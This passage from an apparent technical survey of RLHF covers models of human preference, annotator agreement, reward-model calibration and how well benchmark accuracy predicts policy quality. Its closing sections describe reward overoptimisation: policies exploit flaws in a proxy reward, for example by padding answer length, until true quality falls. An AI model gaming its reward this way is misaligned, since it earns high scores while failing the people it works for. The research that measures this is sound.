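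Errors in the estimate can be harmful when a task has no fixed length. In the van example without the coin, a move towards the destination has an advantage of 0 and a move away has −2. Adding 1.5 to both does not change comparisons between segments of equal length, but driving back and forth now earns 1 per round trip, so a policy that maximises total reward never arrives. If every loop loses reward, maximising total reward favours ending the task, even when continuing would be better.

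Knox and colleagues tested this explanation in 1,080 runs with synthetic choices based on regret. They compared policies that used the fitted advantage as a reward with policies that simply took the action with the highest fitted advantage. Performance differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the sign of the total reward around the most rewarding loop correctly predicted which policy would do better. In the other two, both policies were near-optimal. Adding steps with no reward after the end of a task brought the highest fitted advantage in each state closer to 0, but did not remove the bias entirely.

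Chatbot training largely avoids the problem of loops because it usually treats each response as a complete task. The highest-scoring response is then the same whether the score is interpreted as a reward or an advantage. Knox and colleagues argue that interpreting it as an advantage is more coherent in a conversation with several turns, because an advantage already takes later turns into account, while ignoring them is hard to justify if the score is a reward.

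### Changing how people choose

Researchers can try to make people's choices fit the model instead of changing the model to fit people. Christiano and colleagues did this informally when they told contractors to judge only what happened in the clip. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of doing this in the van game: displaying each segment's partial return or regret, training people to calculate it, and changing only the wording of the question. In the table, "yes" in the fourth column means a statistically significant shift towards the target model. The last column is the researchers' reading of how often the learned rewards led to near-optimal policies.

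| Change | Target | People (changed / control) | Choices fitted better | Policies improved |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Quantity displayed | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Quantity displayed | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | No |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
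| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Question reworded | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Question reworded | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Displaying the quantity is impractical outside an experiment because it requires knowing the true reward. Training is practical, but it meant that people were partly calculating an answer instead of expressing a preference. After training in partial return, for example, they had to say which path had "the highest score so far". People trained in regret and then moved to a new game reported more trouble concentrating, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue. There was also less room for improvement, since the control group already leaned towards regret.

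Rewording the question had small effects. Compared with the neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?", asking which path had better immediate outcomes moved choices towards partial return, while asking which reflected better decision-making barely moved them towards regret. One version of the game had tunnels that sent the van to a random exit. There, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider the van's actual outcome, including luck, but it moved their choices significantly towards regret, which reflects the quality of decisions and ignores luck.

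The groups were small, and the researchers discarded data from 19 of 49 people in the first training experiment and 33 of 60 in the first wording experiment. Still, a question's wording can change which reward a program learns, even when people's goals stay the same.

### How often annotators agree

The usual check on human labels for language models is how often different people choose the same response. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the annotators who produced the training data for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Annotators in a separate group agreed with each other 77.3% of the time.

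In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined individual labels in two later datasets. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored the responses in each of about 12,000 pairs, and the researchers inferred preferences from the scores. Annotators disagreed about the better response in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where everyone had at most a slight preference. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

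These percentages are not directly comparable with InstructGPT's, because with more annotators it is more likely that at least one will disagree. For example, if any two people agreed on 73% of comparisons, everyone chose independently and every comparison were equally hard, four people would all agree on only about half of the comparisons.

Agreement also depends on how researchers count ties. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people comparing research ideas agreed 44% of the time if a tie and a preference count as disagreement, and 90% of the time if only opposite preferences do. Two language models acting as judges gave the same answer as each other 82% of the time, but matched people only about 64% of the time. High agreement between model judges is therefore weak evidence that they reproduce human preferences.

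### Carelessness, taste and unstable answers

Zhang and colleagues read samples of pairs on which annotators disagreed and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair. Length was a cause in 38% of MultiPref cases and 44% of HelpSteer2 cases. In one pair, the two responses to a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32% of cases respectively, and an ambiguous request to 20% and 22%. Errors in the responses, which annotators may have missed or weighed differently, contributed to 14% and 24%.

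Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences, not annotators' mistakes. However, their categories describe the prompts and responses, and none covers an annotator who clicked without reading. A disagreement caused by carelessness could therefore be attributed to a difference in length between the responses. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that repeated ratings of the same item often form separate groups instead of scattering around one value, which is some evidence of real disagreement. With only a few ratings per item, though, such groups can also arise by chance.

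A stronger test is to ask the same person twice. In the repeated comparisons described earlier, people often changed their choice within three days, so some disagreement between annotators would remain even if they all had the same tastes. Because of this inconsistency, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested models only on pairs where someone had called one response "much better".

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for inconsistent scores from the same person in two datasets with scales of roughly 100 points. In PRISM, where people score chatbot responses, 20% of near-identical pairs received scores at least 15 points apart. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the figure was 36%, although the prompts in those pairs were less alike. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.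 Another gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version.

The researchers classified 44 cases in which someone had given clearly different scores to an identical exchange. They judged that 57% showed no real preference and that 32% showed a preference formed on the spot, such as a judgement about whether a neutral answer about a celebrity was balanced or evasive. Only 9% looked like measurement failures, such as a misread response. These percentages are shares of the inconsistent cases, not of all labels. The researchers also inferred people's states of mind from the content, but three different scores for a greeting, for example, could also come from someone moving a slider carelessly.

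Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and varies with the type of content. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, and removing the least consistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers take this as evidence that the inconsistency is not simply noise. But if most prompts were harmful, random answers would also lower the average by pulling it towards the middle of the scale. Both datasets use scores, so their inconsistency rates may overstate how inconsistent people are in direct comparisons, which are often less noisy.

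How to treat a conflicting label depends on its cause. Discarding it makes sense if the annotator misread the response, but hides a minority view if the annotator meant it. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) filters out logical contradictions as errors and models only disagreement that doesn't change the order of the responses. That rule does not cover people who sincerely prefer opposite responses. Keeping every label can also cause problems. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to learn superficial cues such as formatting. The next section covers calibration, which is how well a model's probabilities match the split among annotators.

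### From short clips to long agent tasks

The van experiments can separate partial return from regret because the researchers know the reward, can calculate the best move and can choose pairs for which the two models predict different preferences. Researchers have none of these advantages when they study an AI agent that spends hours changing software. Regret also assumes that people recognise good decisions, and Knox and colleagues expect this to be less true where people have less expertise. A reviewer may not know that a much simpler solution existed, or may see only the finished program.

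Regret and partial return give identical predictions when two runs of a long task start from the same state, both finish, and actions have deterministic outcomes. This is because the first state's value is the same for both runs and the last state's value is zero. The predictions can differ when people compare unfinished runs, or when luck affects the outcome, as when a careless change happens to pass the tests.

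There is little direct evidence from agent tasks. In *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, two people independently compared 23 pairs of runs and agreed on 78% of them, with a kappa of 0.66. The benchmark's efficiency score agreed with one person on only 52% of pairs and with the other on 61%. This small sample suggests that people can agree reasonably well about agents' behaviour, but it doesn't show whether they were judging the decisions, the result or something easier to see, such as the number of steps.

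## Measurements of accuracy and calibration in reward models

The simplest test of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the response people preferred. Accuracy ignores the size of the gap between the two scores. A model that scores the preferred response 0.1 higher gets the same credit as one that scores it 10 higher, although the Bradley–Terry formula turns those gaps into preference probabilities of 52% and nearly 100%. Calibration is meant to capture what accuracy leaves out, but researchers use the word for several properties.

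### Three meanings of calibration

A model is calibrated, in the usual statistical sense, if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Suppose a reward model scores response A two points above response B in each of many pairs, which predicts that people will choose A 88% of the time. If people choose A only 70% of the time, the model is overconfident, and the score gap should have been log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Accuracy doesn't reveal this error, because A is still the better guess in every pair.

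Other researchers call a reward model calibrated if a score means the same thing for every prompt, so that a score of 3 indicates a good answer for both a maths question and a request for a poem. Preference probabilities don't guarantee this, because adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt doesn't change the probabilities. Comparable scores matter when someone wants to reject every answer below a fixed threshold.

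Unless another sense is named, calibration here means the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The word can also mean removing a bias, such as a tendency to overrate long responses, but this can make the probabilities worse. If annotators themselves favour long responses, a model that predicts their choices perfectly will too, and removing that preference will move its probabilities away from their actual choices.

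### Two measures of the error

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort predictions into groups with similar stated probabilities, often ten groups, and compare each group's average with how often the event happened:

ECE = the sum, over groups, of (share of predictions in the group) × |average stated probability − observed frequency|.

If a reward model predicts 100 comparisons with 88% confidence and gets 70 right, and predicts another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 60 right, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.18 and 0. The two groups are the same size, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is the simple average of the gaps, 0.09.

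The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. When the true frequency is q, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

If a reward model assigns a probability of 88% to predictions that are right 70% of the time, its expected Brier score on those comparisons is (0.88 − 0.70)² + 0.70 × 0.30, or about 0.03 + 0.21 = 0.24. Assigning 70% would lower the score to its minimum of 0.21, because the second term comes from disagreement among people. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that predicting the true probability gives the best expected score.

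A reward model can have a low ECE and still be uninformative. If the order of the two responses is random, a model that predicts 50% for every pair has an ECE of 0, but its Brier score of 0.25 shows that its predictions carry no information. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) therefore reports ECE but relies on the Brier score and the log loss to choose between methods. Errors can also cancel within a group of predictions. A model that predicts 70% for two kinds of pair, when the true figures are 60% and 80%, has an ECE of 0 if both kinds are equally common.

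*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model that is well calibrated on pairs but not on whole rankings. Suppose that all six orders of three items are equally likely, and a model gives a third of the probability to one order, a third to its exact reverse, and a twelfth to each of the other four. The model correctly gives each item in a pair an even chance of ranking above the other, but it gives two of the orders twice their true probability. A model that is calibrated on full rankings, by contrast, is also calibrated on pairs and on which item comes first. Expected calibration error is a poor measure for long rankings because the number of possible orders is so large. Fifteen items have more than a trillion, so a model gives almost all of them a probability near zero, and the absolute errors are tiny whether or not the model is any good.

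### What rescaling the scores changes

If a model is overconfident by the same factor everywhere, temperature scaling corrects this by dividing every score by a constant T. Researchers choose the T that minimises the cross-entropy loss on held-out labels. In the example with a gap of 2 and 70% agreement, T is about 2.4. Platt scaling is similar but uses two parameters, a and b, to convert a score or score gap s into the probability σ(a × s + b).

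Dividing all scores by a positive constant T leaves their order unchanged, so best-of-n picks the same response. But it changes the optimal policy under KL-regularised training, because the policy's weights go from exp(r/β) to exp(r/(Tβ)), which has the same effect as multiplying the penalty β by T. In the earlier example with scores of 2, 1 and 0 and β = 1, dividing the scores by 2.36 changes the optimal probabilities from 66.5%, 24.5% and 9% to 48%, 31% and 21%.

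A researcher could therefore get the same effect as temperature scaling by raising β. Temperature scaling also cannot help when the reward model ranks the wrong response first. It has no effect in reinforcement learning algorithms that divide the rewards for each group of responses by the group's standard deviation, because the division cancels any constant factor. Agnihotri and Kapoor left this division out so that the scale of their calibrated reward would affect training.

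### A single score is not a probability

The Bradley–Terry loss contains only differences between scores, so pairwise training does not require a single score to represent a probability. Passing one score through the logistic function gives a value between 0 and 1, but being in that range does not make it a meaningful probability.

Agnihotri and Kapoor tested Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs, on 5,120 model answers whose correctness could be checked. Its raw scores implied a 0.90 probability of being correct where the true rate was 0.47. This isn't a failure at predicting preferences, the task the model was trained for, because subtracting a constant from all its scores would have lowered the implied probabilities without changing any predicted preference.

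After a correction fitted to 100 labelled answers, the reward model had a Brier score of 0.217 (lower is better). Always predicting 47% would have scored 0.249, so the reward scores contained some information about correctness. With the same labels, a system built by FuturixAI, where both researchers work, scored 0.184. This system is a language model with an added output that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. The reward model did better on two benchmarks built from preferred and rejected responses, scoring 0.079 against the system's 0.160 on RM-Bench and 0.153 against 0.214 on RewardBench 2. Each model did best on the kind of question closest to its training.

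### Calibration on RewardBench 2

In five of the six categories of the RewardBench 2 benchmark, including maths, safety and factuality, a reward model scores four responses to a prompt, one of them correct. Prompts in the sixth category have several correct answers. Thies and colleagues used the benchmark to measure top-1 calibration, which concerns the probability that each response is the best of the four. They took reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, converted the four scores into Plackett–Luce probabilities of coming first, pooled the probabilities for all responses and computed the ECE with ten groups. Their appendix gives the conversion as each score divided by the total, without exponentials. That can't be right for models with negative scores, so it is presumably a slip.

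Models with a low ECE tended to have high accuracy, though the two rankings of models did not match exactly. The link was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for maths and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest this is because quality is a matter of degree in the first two categories, whereas a single small error makes a calculation wrong.

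Some of this correlation results from how ECE is calculated. Suppose two models always assign 100% probability to one of four responses and 0% to the others. If the first model's top choice is correct 90% of the time, its probabilities differ from the observed frequencies by 0.10 for the top choice and about 0.03 for each of the other three, giving an ECE of 0.05. If the second model's top choice is correct 60% of the time, its ECE is 0.20. Neither model's probabilities indicate when it is likely to be wrong, but the more accurate model looks four times better calibrated.

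### Models trained to state probabilities

Several recent methods build probabilities into the reward model. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, a language model gives each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. The chance that response A beats response B is the chance that a rating drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B, and training raises this chance for the preferred response. This objective doesn't guarantee calibration, because it keeps pushing preferred responses towards 9 and rejected ones towards 1, much as the Bradley–Terry loss keeps widening the gap between their rewards. A further training step uses labels of "bad", "normal" and "good" to tie the ratings to absolute quality.

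The researchers measured calibration on these three quality levels, using reference labels checked by people and by GPT-4o. The ECE was 26.7% for the original language model, 10.6% after training on preferences and 5.2% after the further step. Accuracy rose from 70% to 81% and then 91%. These figures are hard to compare with those for other reward models because the models here predict a quality level, not a person's choice. The comparison also leaves out a Bradley–Terry model, and the version with the best result had been trained directly on the quality levels.

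In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model without preference pairs. They used a language model to judge how satisfied people were with a chatbot's answer, based on the next message they sent in the conversation. In a sample of 10,000 such messages, 82% expressed no opinion, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. After further filtering, they had 186,000 answers labelled on a four-level scale, and they trained the reward model to predict the probability that an answer exceeds each level. The reward is the answer's expected level.

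To test calibration, they used the score gap between two responses as a measure of confidence and fitted Platt scaling on half of a benchmark. On the other half, the ECE was 2.8%, against 8.8% for ArmoRM, an established reward model. Because the correction used labels from the same benchmark, this is an easier test than calibration on unfamiliar data. When the researchers kept only the half of the pairs with the widest gaps, accuracy rose from 77% to 78% overall to 87%. This result may be more useful in practice, since a system could pass the close cases to a person.

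Peng and colleagues also tested whether scores are comparable across prompts. They took 948 held-out answers, labelled by whether the person had seemed satisfied, and measured how often a randomly chosen good answer outscored a randomly chosen bad one to a different prompt. Their model did significantly better than reward models trained on pairs. This would be expected if pairwise training lets the zero point vary between prompts. However, their model also had an advantage because its training labels came from the same procedure as the test labels.

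#### Matching the split among judges

A language model that acts as a judge can also be trained to state what share of people would prefer each response. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of training such a judge, each with 50,000 votes. The first used 5,000 pairs with ten votes each and taught the judge to state the average vote. The second used reinforcement learning on 50,000 pairs with one vote each, where the reward was 1 minus the squared difference between the judge's stated probability and the vote.

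Single votes are enough to train a calibrated judge because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. If 70% of voters prefer B, a judge that always assigns B a probability of 100% has an expected penalty of 0.30, while one that assigns 70% has an expected penalty of 0.21. The judge therefore learns to output 70% without being given the split.

| Method | Gemma-2-9B: ECE | Gemma-2-9B: Brier | Qwen-2.5-7B: ECE | Qwen-2.5-7B: Brier |
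|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Untrained, probability stated in words | 0.118 | 0.162 | 0.185 | 0.228 |
| Untrained, probability of answering "A" or "B" | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.210 | 0.213 |
| The same, with temperature scaling | 0.083 | 0.122 | 0.153 | 0.165 |
| Trained on ten votes per pair | 0.097 | 0.126 | 0.134 | 0.139 |
| Reinforcement learning on one vote per pair | 0.088 | 0.095 | 0.102 | 0.110 |

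Reinforcement learning had the best Brier scores with both models, probably because having ten times as many different pairs helped more than having cleaner labels. But plain temperature scaling, which fits only one parameter, had a slightly better ECE with Gemma, so Li and colleagues overstate their results a little when they describe their methods as better on all metrics.

Gemini 2.5 Flash generated the votes by playing randomly chosen personas, so a judge could match their distribution perfectly and still misjudge how often human annotators disagree. Li and colleagues also tested the judges on human labels, but there they measured agreement with the majority rather than calibration.

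The order of the responses can also affect the verdict of a judge that sees both at once. For example, it might give B an 80% chance of being better, then give A a 40% chance when the order is swapped, which adds up to 120% instead of 100%. For Gemma, the average discrepancy fell from 19 percentage points with raw token probabilities to 10 after reinforcement learning. Order does not affect a reward model that scores each response separately.

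#### Averaging over several rewards

Fitting a single reward can also cause overconfidence, because many rewards may explain the data about equally well. If two such rewards give A a 95% and a 65% chance of winning, their average of 80% reflects the uncertainty better than either. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, keep a probability distribution over the parameters of a reward network, update it after each comparison and average the predictions of networks drawn from it.

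On a simulated walking robot, their method had the lowest ECE of the five methods tested. Its Brier score was second best, behind that of an ensemble, a set of separately trained networks. These results come from three runs on one task, and a simulator generated the choices from the Bradley–Terry model, so the form of the model was guaranteed to be correct. Across 12 tasks, policies trained on each method's learned rewards performed about equally well.

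### Calibration on a policy's own responses

A reward model calibrated on a fixed dataset may not stay calibrated on the responses of a policy that is learning from it. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested this while training a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on maths problems. They fitted Platt scaling once, on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, and then froze the reward. On 25,600 of the policy's own answers, the reward model's ECE was 0.074. A judge that used the same underlying language model but took its probabilities from next-token predictions had an ECE of 0.141.

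The better-calibrated reward did not clearly produce a better policy. Training with it raised accuracy on a test of 500 problems from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 75.5% for the policy trained with the other judge. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two policies runs from −0.5 to 3.1 percentage points. A policy trained on the true answers reached 76.9%, and one trained on random rewards reached 72.8%. The difference was small partly because the algorithm learns by comparing eight answers to the same problem, and better probabilities could add little in the 57% of cases where all eight were right or all eight were wrong.

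Calibration got worse when the problems changed. On a set of problems that the policy mostly failed, the reward model's average predicted probability of correctness was 0.28, but only 17% of answers were correct. In a separate set of programming answers, only 74% of those that the uncorrected model scored above 0.9 were correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest that a model that reads code without running it cannot identify every case in which the code would fail.

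Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, found larger errors in process reward models, which score unfinished solutions step by step. People often read such a score as the probability that the solution will reach a correct answer. Park and colleagues estimated the true probability by having a language model finish each partial solution many times. For one leading process reward model, the ECE on a standard maths test was 0.10 when a strong language model wrote the solutions and 0.28 when a weak one did. On harder competition problems, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.51. Most of the errors were overestimates.

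The score could hardly have been right for both language models, since the chance of finishing a solution correctly depends on which model finishes it, and the process reward model doesn't have that information. Adjusting the scores with a single temperature cannot fix this either. That method worked reasonably well where the scores were uniformly too high, but often failed on the competition problems. Park and colleagues instead retrained the reward model's final layer on success rates measured for each language model, which reduced the ECE on the competition problems to 0.10 or less. The ECE of 0.004 for the weakest language model is less impressive than it looks, because that model solves only 0.4% of the problems and always predicting failure would do about as well.

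Their work also gives a practical reason to care about calibration even when nobody trains on the scores. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts needed for a 99% chance of at least one success is

log(0.01) / log(1 − p),

rounded up. This is 7 attempts for p = 0.5 and 90 for p = 0.05. A system that believes 0.5 when the truth is 0.05 will stop after 7 attempts, with a 30% chance of having found a correct answer. In Park and colleagues' experiments, the uncorrected scores were so optimistic that the system made barely more than one attempt per problem. With corrected scores, the weakest model used 64% of the full budget of 64 attempts on the standard test and solved 46.2% of the problems, close to the 47.6% it solved with the full budget.

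### Correcting for length and authorship

Correcting a bias has to change which response wins in some comparisons, which temperature scaling never does. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (ICLR 2025), Huang, Qiu and colleagues treat a reward model's score as the sum of the response's real quality and a bias that depends on its length. They estimate the bias from the average score of responses of similar length and subtract it from the score. The method needs no retraining or new labels.

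Suppose that responses of about 100 words score 1.0 on average and those of about 300 words score 2.5. A 100-word response that scores 2.0 is 1.0 above the average for its length, while a 300-word response that scores 3.0 is only 0.5 above. The length correction therefore ranks the shorter response higher, even though its raw score is lower. A more refined version fits a smooth curve of score against length instead of using simple averages. Across 33 reward models, the correction raised accuracy on the original RewardBench by an average of 3.11 points.

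The method relies on length being unrelated to quality in the sample. If longer answers are better because the questions need detail, subtracting the average also removes credit for quality. The maths experiment by Agnihotri and Kapoor shows that longer responses aren't always a symptom of bias. The policy trained on their reward went from 837 to 1,056 tokens per answer, but the policy trained on the true answers also reached 1,049. Bias and quality are harder to separate in data on people's preferences, since annotators often disagree about length.

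*CHARM* (2025) applies a similar idea to a different bias, in which reward models overrate the responses of particular language models. It checks reward scores against Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models. If two models' ratings differ by 100 points, the higher-rated one should win 64% of the time, which corresponds to an average score gap of about 0.58 under the Bradley–Terry model. A reward model that predicts an even split for this pair is overrating the weaker model's responses. *CHARM* uses such discrepancies to adjust the scores and build corrected preference data for further training, and reports higher accuracy on RM-Bench and on the hard chat questions in RewardBench. Because an Elo rating describes a model's average performance, it can show that a model's answers are overrated but not which ones. The ratings also reflect any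 biases of the website's voters.

### Does accuracy predict the quality of the policy?

Developers choose reward models largely by their accuracy on benchmarks, assuming that a more accurate model will train a better policy. One difficulty is that the same model can score very differently on different benchmarks. Peng and colleagues list INF-ORM, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, as scoring 95.1% on RewardBench but 54.0% on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse response is often the more polished one and guessing would score 50%.

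Averages also hide trade-offs. Peng and colleagues' filtering corrected 572 of 186,000 labels, all in cases where someone had complained about a justified refusal. Without those corrections, the model's accuracy fell from 90% to 29% at preferring a proper refusal, but rose from 72% to 97% at preferring a helpful answer to a harmless question. Developers could not see from a combined score that the model now usually failed to prefer proper refusals.

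Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) designed *RewardBench 2* partly to better predict how well reward models perform in later use. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original benchmark. Their scores on it correlate strongly with the quality of best-of-n selection but predict reinforcement learning results less reliably. A high-scoring reward model could still train a policy poorly if the two were built from different base models, so the highest-scoring reward model is not always the best choice for a given policy.

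In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation: Are We Barking up the Wrong Tree?*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the resulting policy, using a synthetic setting with a known ground truth. Accuracy had only a weak positive correlation with policy quality, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. How well accuracy predicted policy quality also depended on which responses the researchers used to measure accuracy.

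*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, by Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), examines how to choose the test responses in a benchmark. They recommend that the preferred and rejected responses differ in correctness but as little as possible in style, that the benchmark compare many responses per prompt, and that the responses come from a variety of models. They also warn against tuning a benchmark only to predict overoptimisation, because the benchmarks that predicted it best were worse at predicting some kinds of downstream performance.

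Peng and colleagues compared ArmoRM with two reward models of their own. ArmoRM scored higher on the original RewardBench, at 90.4% against 83.6% and 86.0%, but lower on the hard part of RM-Bench, at 55.8% against 68.6% and 69.7%. They then used ArmoRM and their own reward to train the same chatbot, repeatedly picking the best and worst of eight responses and training the chatbot to prefer the best. Its average over six tests rose from 58.1 to 60.4 with ArmoRM and to 62.6 with their reward. RM-Bench predicted which reward would produce the better chatbot and RewardBench did not, but one pair of reward models cannot establish which benchmark is generally more reliable.

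#### Reward variance

High accuracy also doesn't guarantee that a reward model will train a policy efficiently. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is extremely slow when the reward has low variance over the policy's own responses, meaning that most of them get nearly the same score. This holds however accurate the reward model is.

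To see how this works, suppose a policy can give three responses. At each step, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm changes a response's log-probability weight in proportion to

(its current probability) × (its score − the policy's average score).

| Response | Current probability | True reward | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Poor | 49.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 49.5% | 0.8 | 0.01 | 1 |
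| Excellent | 1% | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

The accurate model orders all three pairs correctly, while the less accurate one ranks the good response above the excellent one. But the accurate model barely distinguishes the two responses that the policy gives 99% of the time. At the first training step, the less accurate model raises the true reward about 90 times as fast because it moves the policy from the poor response to the good one. It eventually keeps the policy at a true reward of 0.8 instead of the possible 1, so the better model to train with depends on how long training lasts.

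The same reward model could train another policy well. If that policy gave the excellent response a probability of 50% instead of 1%, the accurate model's scores would vary widely and the policy would learn quickly. Accuracy measured on a fixed set of responses can't capture this difference, because it doesn't depend on the policy. The groups of eight answers in Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment are an extreme case, since the policy learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same score.

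Calibrating a reward model can slow policy learning. Temperature scaling with T = 2.4 divides the variance of the reward by almost 6, and a model that correctly predicts an even split of opinion gives both responses the same reward, so the policy gets no signal to favour either. Larger steps can recover the lost speed, but only if the scores were too small everywhere.

Even an accurate reward with plenty of variance can fail if optimisation steers the policy towards the few cases the reward gets wrong. In some of the robot experiments described later, high overall accuracy hid an error in the reward that the policy then exploited. There are also proofs that a reward can have a low average error and still produce a policy far worse than the best one.

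## Language-model experiments that optimise a proxy against a known gold reward

A reward model can match people's preferences on most pairs of responses and still be a bad target for strong optimisation. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model fitted to people's comparisons of summaries. To test the effect of stronger optimisation, they trained several policies against an early version of that reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and asked people to compare the results with summaries by the people who wrote the posts. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under stronger optimisation, the reward model predicted further gains but people liked the summaries less, and eventually its predictions were anti-correlated with people's choices.

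Over-optimisation also happens with scores that are not learned from preferences. When Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n to optimise ROUGE, a formula that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with any of their reward models.

These measurements are expensive. The training comparisons alone took thousands of hours of labelling, and every new policy has to go back to the judges. If opinion is evenly split, measuring how often people prefer a policy's output to within one percentage point (one standard error) takes 2,500 comparisons, and a curve needs many such points. Later researchers therefore replaced the judges with a gold model:

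1. They choose a large reward model and treat its scores as the truth.
2. The gold model labels pairs of responses, preferring the one it scores higher.
3. They fit a proxy, usually a smaller model, to those labels.
4. They optimise a policy against the proxy and score its responses with both models.

Once the gold model exists, another measurement costs only computing time.

### Two curves for the gold reward

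Gao and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind. Their 6-billion-parameter gold model came from InstructGPT, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, and they held out a tenth of these for testing. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

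Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. After trying various formulas, they found that these fitted the gold reward well:

- best-of-n: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b × log d).

Each method has its own fitted constants a and b, which may also differ between proxies. Broadly, a describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b describes how strongly the gains then fade.

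For best-of-n, the derivative of the gold reward with respect to d is a − 2bd, so the reward peaks at d = a/(2b), with a height of a²/(4b). (One caption in the paper mistakenly gives a/(2b) as the maximum score.) The reward returns to its starting value at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak.

With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which best-of-n reaches at about n = 1,400. Increasing n to 60,000 raises d to 3.16 and lowers the gold reward only to 1.16. Best-of-n overoptimises slowly because each additional nat takes nearly three times as many draws.

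For reinforcement learning, the derivative is a − b − b log d. The peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), and its height is b times that distance. Because of the exponential, a small change in b moves the peak a long way. With a = 1, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 nats to 41 and raises its height from 1.8 to 2.2. The formula cannot be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues tried alternatives with a finite slope, but these extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

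The best evidence for the best-of-n curve is that it extrapolated well. The researchers chose the formula from data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats) before running the experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

Gao and colleagues think the gold reward falls mostly because of responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. The researchers had seen policies produce very long answers in other experiments with the same setup. If the proxy were just the gold reward plus normally distributed noise, the gold reward would rise more slowly than the proxy but would never fall, as a later section explains.

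### What moves the peak

Larger proxies allowed more optimisation. As the proxies grew, *b* fell smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of parameters. In reinforcement learning, the same value of *a* fitted proxies of every size, so a larger proxy mainly reduced the later losses.

More data also helped, though a and b changed less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. Averaged over proxy sizes, the loss on held-out pairs was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes, and 0.655 after one pass through 8,000, compared with 0.693 for guessing.

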